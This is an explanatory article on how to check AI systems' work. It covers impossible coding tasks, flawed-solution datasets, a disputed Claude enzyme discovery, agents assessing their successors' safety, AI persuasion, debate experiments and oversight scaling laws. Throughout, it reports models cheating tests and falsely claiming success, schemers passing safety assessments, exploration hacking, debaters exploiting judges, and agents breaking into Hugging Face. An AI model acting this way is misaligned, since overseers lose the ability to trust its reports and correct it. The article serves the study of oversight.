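Experimenters can avoid the circularity by arranging the right answer in advance. One way is to set a coding task that no honest program can pass, for instance by writing tests that contradict the instructions, so any program that passes must have exploited the tests. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind, but in their own main tests they set the pass mark above the best honest result they had measured. An honest run might still reach that mark, so they needed a panel to decide which runs were cheating.

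Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures for impossible coding tasks, which they credit to the models' developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because one counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports. They also don't give the rate on ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues say that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and an impossible task is the extreme case.

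Both figures describe the models, not the reviewers. To test the reviewers, an experimenter could mix runs on impossible tasks with ordinary ones without telling them, then count the false successes they accept. If a model cheats in 45 of 100 runs and the reviewers flag 40 of those 45, they miss 11% of the runs with cheating. METR could do something similar by adding runs with known cheating to the roughly 1,000 it examines in a typical evaluation.

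### Errors that experts have marked

Researchers can't make impossible versions of most tasks that need checking, so they also collect solutions with known mistakes. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, the invented language from their earlier experiment. Each contains correct and flawed solutions, and for most of the flawed ones, experts have recorded where or what the mistake is.

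The flaws in the medical set are a language model's own mistakes on questions the researchers chose because they were hard for models. Experts wrote the flawed answers in the set of advanced science questions, and a model wrote those in another set on request. The researchers then gave several AI models from 2024 and 2025 two tasks, saying whether a solution was flawed and identifying the flaw.

| Material | Flaws correctly identified by the best AI model | Comparison |
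|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 80.4% | 34.4%, one clinician |
| Surgery solutions, sentence by sentence | 81.9% | 84.6%, majority of three clinicians |
| Advanced science solutions | 69.1% | 78.5%, an AI model that also saw the correct solution |
| Arguments about programs that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4%, human experts |

The medical comparison may make the AI look better than it is. The clinician worked alone, but several clinicians had established the right answers, and the researchers acknowledge that a panel might have scored higher. They also used another AI model to decide whether a checker had named the same flaw as the expert, so some scores may depend on how the checker phrased the description.

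On the advanced science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at finding the mistake. A test that scores only verdicts gives full credit to a checker who rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and that checker may well accept the next flawed solution.

The arguments in the last row of the table are the most worrying for oversight. They reach the correct verdict on whether a program works but give a faulty explanation, and both models and people often missed the fault. Recchia and colleagues think flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong. Someone who checks a long report by asking whether its conclusion sounds right will therefore miss many faults in its reasoning.

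### Mistakes nobody thought to plant

An editor can also use planted errors to estimate the total number of real ones. Suppose the editor plants 50 errors in a set of reports, and the checkers find 40 of them along with 20 real errors. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, they have found 80% of the real errors, so there are 25 in total and 5 remain. But if real errors are harder to spot and the checkers catch only 40% of them, there are 50 in total and 30 remain. The editor can't tell from these results which case applies.

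Recchia and colleagues accept that introducing flaws on purpose is somewhat artificial, and warn that the mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model, or one trained to win debates, would produce. Using a model's natural mistakes, as in the medical set, solves part of the problem, but a mistake enters the dataset only if an expert recognises it. If all the experts overlook a mistake, they mark the solution as correct, and a checker who spots it loses a point. Auditing a random sample of real outputs would have the same limitation. The auditor wouldn't have to guess which errors to plant, but someone would still have to recognise the errors.

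Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and reviewers may miss these even when they are easy to correct. Experts who write flawed solutions draw on mistakes they have seen from students, colleagues, or earlier models. A checker that catches every error in those solutions has shown only that it can find errors people already know how to look for.

Impossible tasks are better at exposing cheating by methods that no expert had imagined, because no honest run can pass them. But few subjects allow such tasks. An experimenter can write contradictory software tests, but would find it much harder to set a medical question to which every confident answer must be wrong. A model may also behave well on an impossible task because it has recognised the test. METR observed substantial awareness of its situation in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the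 evaluation environment.

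## Who outside the developer can check: an enzyme discovery and an AI-written safety assessment

To find an error in research, an expert has to understand the work and have access to it. Jacobson found two such experts with a couple of emails when he checked the president's claim about crime. AI research sometimes has them too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in biology, and within days a biologist outside the company was disputing it in detail. A few months earlier, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had described a harder case, in which AI agents help to judge whether their own successors are safe. In that case, there might be no outsider who knows the work well enough to check it.

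### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Anthropic set up a biology research group in the spring and announced its first results on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude, the company's AI model, with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a second gene, which codes for a protein of unknown function, and a long row of repeating DNA. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has a row of repeats, which explains much of the interest in the new system. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

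Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to CNN reporting in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*. One agent noticed DNA repeats next to an odd-looking enzyme gene and filed a report for people to review.

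In the technical preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that ordinary search software looks for features specified in advance, so it misses other unusual features. They base their case for autonomy on the session transcripts, in which they found that Claude had read the DNA directly and recognised the repeats. They also found that the array is highly active when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that it appears as separate RNA units.

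The discovery was only partly new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 Journal of Virology article that had already described a reverse transcriptase in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, with a non-coding region beside it. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had found the enzyme, but claimed that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the repeats and the accessory protein, as quoted in PJ Media's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026).

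Anthropic wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system. Reuters wrote "helped discover" in the version Deccan Chronicle published as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but nobody yet knows what ART does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the preliminary results "don't demonstrate gene editing". All six of the preprint's authors work at Anthropic, and no journal had reviewed the paper.

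### The biologist who recognised it

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that the finding matched his own group's unpublished work. The New York Times reported his objection in an article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to a summary in The Insider, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. His group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself.

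Mestre had also been using Claude constantly for three years, and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes. In an interview with Anadolu Agency, which Sabah published as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said Claude had access to his Drive and Slack.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team could not see them. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished.

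His accusation was narrower than some headlines suggested. He told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of taking his group's work on purpose, and that he had no way to prove it. He thought information about his group's work might have reached the model through training, but he considered it more likely that the search had drawn on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave some support to the second explanation by pointing out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

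Coincidence is a third possibility. Research groups often converge on the same result, and here both groups were studying an enzyme already in the literature and data from the same experiment. In November Anthropic announced that Claude had helped show that bacteria and phages can build vaults, hollow structures previously confirmed only in more complex organisms. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Mestre had been using Claude to write software that models how such vaults assemble, and that he found the overlap suspicious. Anthropic again denied any influence. Two overlaps are harder to attribute to chance than one, but other scientists had already found vault-like genes in simple organisms, so the subject was not obscure.

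### Which parts an outsider could check

| Claim | What would settle it | Who has that |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene | The phages' DNA sequences | Biologists with access to the sequence data |
| The array produces separate RNAs | The data from 2022, or a new experiment | Anthropic, Mestre's group and laboratories that repeat the work |
| Mestre's group noticed the system first | Dated drafts, files and messages | Mestre's group |
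| Claude worked without Mestre's material and with little human direction | Training data, exact prompts and full transcripts | Anthropic |
| ART can edit genes | Experiments on what it does | Nobody yet |

Outsiders can check the biology much as they can check a crime statistic. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing at MIT and the Broad Institute, could read the preprint and call the finding "genuinely intriguing". Mestre could recognise the system from its description, and others could compare his dated files with Anthropic's announcement.

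The fourth row is different. Anthropic published the gist of its instruction to Claude but not the exact prompts, according to The Irish Times. Although Mestre knows the biology as well as anyone, neither he nor Zhang can inspect the training data.

An auditor with access could make progress by searching the training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts. The auditor could also repeat the whole original search many times with the same prompts, using both the current model and an older one that Anthropic trained before Mestre uploaded anything. If the older model flagged the array about as often as the current one, a leak would not be needed to explain the discovery. If it flagged the array less often, the result would be ambiguous, because newer models are also better at this kind of work.

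### An assessment that the next system is safe

In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues examined a plan that several researchers have proposed for making very capable AI systems safe. AI agents would do a growing share of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Agent N, working with human researchers, would study Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer would deploy Agent N+1, which would then join the team assessing Agent N+2.

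A useful assessment must both show that the risk is low and be calibrated. If a developer made a hundred assessments that each put the risk of scheming at 1%, about one of the hundred systems should turn out to be scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a team of people and agents that tries to do good work and still produces a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside two fairly obvious ways for the plan to fail: Agent N might sabotage the research, or the team might know it had found no way to make Agent N+1 safe.

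The reason is the kind of task. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have a clear test of success. Others have none, but people judge them well anyway. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define one. In a third group, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, there is no clear test and human judgement is systematically flawed. Jain and colleagues' majority votes cancelled some of their raters' individual slips, but a vote can't cancel a systematic mistake that most of the voters share.

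Two tasks of this kind are central to a safety assessment. The first is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Somebody must then judge how much these substitutes reveal about the system itself. The second is combining many pieces of evidence whose uncertainties overlap.

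In the early stages, people would make these judgements while agents ran the experiments. Even then, an agent told to look for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and what to report. Later, agents would invent the measures and assemble the assessments themselves. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to a funding body reviewing a grant's results. A flaw in an agent's measure would then affect all later research that used it.

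### Why the agents' errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also make errors that nobody notices, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to find when AI agents do the research.

1. Developers optimise agents for human approval more heavily than human researchers are ever optimised for it. The errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers miss, for the same reason that the checker's catch rate fell from 50% to 10% in the earlier calculation about training.

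2. Agents make mistakes that people would not. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it under the name "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Models can also recognise the author of a text from subtle clues, so information may leak through channels that a human reviewer would never think to check.

3. Like AI checkers, agents are likely to make the same errors as one another. Ten agents trained against one reward model, for instance, inherit the same biases from it.

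4. Agents produce a great deal of research. An assessment may cite so much of it that nobody can trace how the pieces depend on one another, and reviewers who are short of time will look at each piece less carefully.

5. Some arguments may be beyond any human reader, because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that a model has learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers can't find the error in an argument that they can't follow.

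These reasons are not equally well supported. Experiments with AI judges have shown models exploiting a checker's mistakes, which supports the first. Community Notes had a surge of notes and a fixed supply of raters, which gives some support to the fourth. The fifth concerns systems that don't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but no measurements, and they say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than reviewed human research. They also accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

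Agents are easier to review than human scientists in one respect. A developer can keep a complete record of what an agent did and rerun the agent under changed conditions, as an auditor could with Anthropic's search for enzymes. Nobody can rerun a human scientist's last four years of work. This advantage helps most with the second reason, since reruns may expose an odd habit, and least with the fifth.

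### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues use an example to show the problem of combining evidence. Agent N writes ten papers, each providing evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the findings are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten papers may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher than it looks.

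Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that before reading anything, a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. Suppose also that a reassuring result is three times as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, each one divides the odds by three:

0.25 / 3^10 ≈ 0.000004

That is about 1 chance in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the experiments would look equally reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. After *n* reassuring papers, the odds of scheming are

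0.25 × (0.9 / 3^n + 0.1)

One paper lowers the probability of scheming from 20% to about 9%, three lower it to 3.2%, and ten lower it to 2.4%, or about 1 in 41. A hundred papers would still leave it at 2.4%, because almost all of the remaining doubt is about the theory, which none of the papers tests. After ten papers, a reviewer who treats the papers as independent evidence underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly 6,000, although every paper reported its results correctly.

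A single study that tested the theory and cut the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about 0.25%. That would be more useful than any number of further papers that assume the theory is right. But someone has to notice an assumption before anyone can test it, and nobody has estimated the chance that a hidden assumption is wrong.

Real cases would be messier because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training to protect its goals, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once. The team could ask an agent to choose a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

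### When later events come too late

Scientists have recovered from long-held false beliefs. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced physicists to give it up. They could recover because someone was able to run a decisive experiment and the error did little harm in the meantime. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

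The enzyme case has the same safety margin. If ART turns out to do nothing of interest, biologists will have lost some laboratory time and investors some money. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a scheming system, which might do harm before anyone discovered the mistake. Errors would also accumulate from one generation to the next. If each approval of a new system had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of five correct approvals in a row would be 0.95^5, or about 77%. After one wrong approval, a scheming agent would help write the next assessment.

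The strength of this argument depends on how misalignment would first appear. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because users noticed the behaviour. If dangerous systems also misbehaved in small ways first, developers could learn from deployment as engineers learn from minor faults. The worry applies to systems that behave well until a failure would be serious, and how common those would be is an open question.

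### Nobody knows enough, or nobody gets in

"There are no outside experts" can mean that no person understands the subject well enough to judge the system's work, as in the fifth reason above, or that people with the necessary knowledge can't see what they would need to see. Mestre faced the second problem in judging how Claude had made its discovery. Most disputes about present AI systems are also of the second kind, which is easier to fix because a developer can grant access but can't produce knowledge that nobody has.

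In 2026, some outside evaluators worked with material that the public never sees, but in each case they depended on the developer to provide it. METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, although OpenAI's staff had to approve its post before publication. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

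On 12 September, eleven days before the enzyme announcement, Amodei proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators from outside organisations. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development…* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

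The pledges changed what the two companies had promised. An evaluator inside a company could in principle follow a model through training, whereas one who arrives shortly before release sees only the finished product. METR had said it would need this kind of deep access to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour. The value of the pledges depends mostly on whether evaluators may open the training data and internal records, and whether they may publish without the company's approval. Evaluators also need subject knowledge, since an embedded cybersecurity specialist could not have judged Mestre's complaint without help from somebody who can read phage genomes.

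More access would do little about the first meaning. An embedded evaluator who can open every file still has to judge whether ten papers share a mistaken theory, and a year spent among people who hold that theory may make the mistake harder to see.

### Finding truths without an answer key

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, doubts that the first problem is as new as it sounds. He points out that scientists have found truths for centuries without anyone who could confirm them in advance, partly by seeing which ideas solved practical problems or predicted the results of experiments.

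Besides outcomes, he credits markets, which reward people before the outcome arrives because investors will pay for an idea they expect to work. He thinks much scientific progress comes from people who care about a problem, work on it for years in good faith and share what they find. He is sceptical of peer review because many fields where researchers write for reviewers' approval have produced results that others could not reproduce.

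In Anthropic's work on vaults, researchers could test Claude's proposals by experiment. Claude proposed 44 genes, and the team put them into *E. coli* bacteria. Fifteen yielded proteins that the team could purify, and electron microscopy showed that 7 of those formed vault-like structures. Nobody needed to know in advance which 7 would succeed, or to understand why Claude had chosen them. Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments, and the researchers could see that for themselves. The test is less reliable for failures, because a protein that won't form in *E. coli* might still form in its own host. Another laboratory could order the same genes and repeat the work without Anthropic's permission.

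In safety assessments, the argument holds for anything that can be tested soon and with few resources. A team could ask its agents to predict whether a monitoring system will catch misbehaviour that researchers have planted, then run the experiment. A few such tests might act as a check on a much larger amount of untested work, because agents that had learned to approve one another's arguments would still have to get the tested predictions right. The person who suggested this in reply to Hubinger had not yet tried it.

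The argument doesn't extend to the most important prediction, whether an AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training agents to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that the skill carries over to judging whether a system schemes. They object that such training can be no better than the experiments. If an honesty test doesn't measure honesty, an agent that predicts its results perfectly has learned nothing about honesty. Markets have a similar weakness, since a bet that a system will cause a catastrophe pays out too late to be useful. The assessment also can't assume that the agents are acting in good faith, because that is what it is supposed to find out.

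### Original authors as judges

Another reply is that experts can judge AI research well when they already know the question from their own work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The projects were unpublished, so the agents could not simply look up the findings. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

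This is encouraging for expert review, because the authors were not persuaded just because the code ran and the report was finished. It also shows that the agents' engineering skill did not extend to the research as a whole, which fits the distinction between tasks with a clear test of success and tasks without one.

Two rejections can't show how often such judges would accept a bad result. Even if they accepted 78% of what agents gave them, they would reject two results in a row about 5% of the time. The study also doesn't measure false positives, since that would require wrong results that the authors accepted. Nor can it rule out that sound results were rejected, because authors who have spent months on a question have their own answer in mind and may mark down a sound result that reaches a different one. A larger study could mix agents' work with that of human researchers, hide which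 was which, and plant known flaws in some of it.

The main limitation of this reply is that the authors could judge the agents' work because they had already done the research themselves. Bowkis and colleagues likewise recommend completed projects as test material because the answers are known. But a developer would use research agents chiefly for questions that nobody has answered yet, and its reviewers would be in Mestre's position only if some of them happened to have been working on the same problem for years.

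## Checkers who are weaker than the system they judge

The researchers who rejected the AI agents' work on their own projects still understood those projects better than the agents did. When a system knows more than its checker, the checker has to rely partly on the system's explanations. This is risky if the system can make a wrong answer convincing. In written conversation, AI systems now change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders.

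### AI systems against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. Participants did not know which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, and the researchers counted only the shift beyond that group's.

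The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They faced ordinary Prolific workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international contest. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

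| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

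All five leads are statistically significant. The coaching gave debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by about a point, which could have been chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

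The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

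The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less. Participants could hardly tell how accurate their partner was, since the share of the partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

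A checker is in a better position than these participants, who weren't told to look for errors and were discussing policies on which reasonable people differ. The experiments therefore don't show how often a checker would accept a false answer. They do suggest that a checker should limit how much a system may write, although this only reduces the system's persuasiveness to that of a very good human persuader and doesn't make it truthful.

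### How AI debate works

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, sets a second persuasive system against the first. Its basic form has four steps.

1. Two copies of a model receive the same question and take opposite answers.
2. They make short statements over several rounds, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks a winner.
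4. The developer rewards the winner, and repeats the process over many questions so that both copies get better at winning.

Training models through debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training makes the model more honest even on questions the judge could not have answered alone. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, gives no reward for pointing out the flaw in an answer.

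A weak judge could settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Suppose a system states the total of 1,024 invoices, its opponent disputes it, and the judge has time to read only one invoice. The system must give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is also false, and the opponent points to it. The system then splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds the dispute is over a single invoice, which the judge reads. With ten additions and one invoice, the judge will catch any false total if the opponent has the real figures.

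### People as judges of AI debates

Most real questions don't split so neatly. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were 68 Prolific workers, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides over three rounds, and rated the claim again. For comparison, the same judges rated claims after consulting a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time.

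| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with the adviser. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could have been chance. Debate improved both groups by about 7 points, so the gap between them came from the adviser, which misled mainstream judges more. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. In the version that Rahman and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, people also judged climate claims, and debate beat the single adviser by 4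 to 10 points across the two subjects.

Debate can easily outperform an adviser that is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing a wrong one. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right 70% of the time would have made them as accurate as debate did, and one that was right 90% of the time would have brought them to about 79%. Many current systems are more reliable than that on factual questions. The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how reliable the system is, or when it may be trying to mislead.

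*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment with stronger debaters and less familiar subjects. Each of its 507 participants judged one question about a scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and slipped from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. The debate group started about ten points lower, so the final gap of about nine points is a better guide to the benefit than the 16-point rise. The debate group's final accuracy was also only about eight points above the 50% expected from guessing.

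Training requires so many verdicts that AI judges would have to make most of them, and debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Having panels of AI judges discuss a case could also make verdicts worse. On panels of three copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). On panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

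Earlier evidence is also mixed. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it did not reliably beat a judge working alone when the debaters and the judge had the same information. In the DeepMind experiments, showing raters two opposing reports did not help either.

### Oversight as a contest with ratings

These experiments each compare one kind of judge with one kind of debater. To ask what happens as the difference grows, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They give both sides Elo ratings, the measure chess players use. If the stronger side leads by *d* points, the weaker side's expected score is

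E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d / 400))

The weaker side should win about one game in 11 at a gap of 400 points, and about one in 101 at a gap of 800.

The success of oversight depends on the game as well as on general ability, because skill at a game may rise quickly or slowly as general ability increases. Engels and colleagues estimated this relationship for four games. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game in which some players hide their role), 10.0% in finding a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

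These estimates already allow for a chain of intermediate overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The plan in which Agent N assesses Agent N+1 has the same structure. Splitting a gap into smaller steps does not always help. If each side's skill matches its general rating, one overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time. With one intermediate overseer, each of the two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time.

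The chain helps if overseeing is easier than evading. Suppose the overseer has a 300-point advantage when the two sides are equally able. A one-step chain then succeeds 36% of the time, a two-step chain 41% and a four-step chain 33%. Adding steps makes each one safer by narrowing the gap at each step, but every extra step is another chance of a wrong approval.

### Why debate need not follow the curve

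The rating formula describes a contest between the checker and the system. In a debate between two copies of a model, the copies compete with each other and the checker only judges. The copies are equally able however capable the model becomes, so the result depends on how much of an advantage the truth gives. Under the formula, the 70.1% accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' experiment corresponds to a lead of about 148 points, although part of that lead came from what the judges already knew.

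If better debaters find more flaws in a false argument, the advantage of arguing for the truth should grow with the debaters' ability. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found some evidence that it does. They compared the rewards an AI system would receive for arguing the true answer and for arguing the false one. The judge's accuracy can hide this difference, because a judge who believed everything would be very accurate as long as the system was truthful, but would give it no reason to stay truthful.

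In one test, the reward for arguing for the truth was larger when debaters were more persuasive. This did not hold for a single adviser who answered the judge's questions. But the test used only 100 school-level arithmetic problems and one small AI model as judge, and the models argued for false answers on instruction. A model that had learned to deceive might argue for them more convincingly.

Carro and colleagues summarise two 2026 experiments on training with debate, which had mixed results. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. When the debaters are equally capable, neither has an advantage over the other, but the judge still has blind spots, and both debaters earn rewards for finding them.

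### The conditions in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what would have to be true for debate to justify trusting a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In this case, a slightly superhuman AI system would do research inside an AI company, and the worry is that it might sabotage the work. The developer would have to defend four claims:

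1. Training has brought the debaters close to the point where neither could win more by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of mistakes below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that many mistakes.

The first claim fails if a debater holds back its best counterarguments, which a model might do so that training doesn't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting it but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The second claim depends on human judges reliably rewarding correct answers on the questions they see, so a systematic mistake that many judges share could undermine it.

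The third and fourth claims depend on low stakes. If one bad decision can cost at most £10,000 and the developer updates the system after every 50 decisions, a new kind of mistake can cost up to £500,000 before training corrects it. In the sketch, the research copy runs in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and is then reset, which keeps this figure small. The sketch also excludes questions that depend on value judgements and assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman. Approving a more capable successor for wide release would not be a low-stakes decision, and the sketch offers only ideas for extending the argument to such cases.

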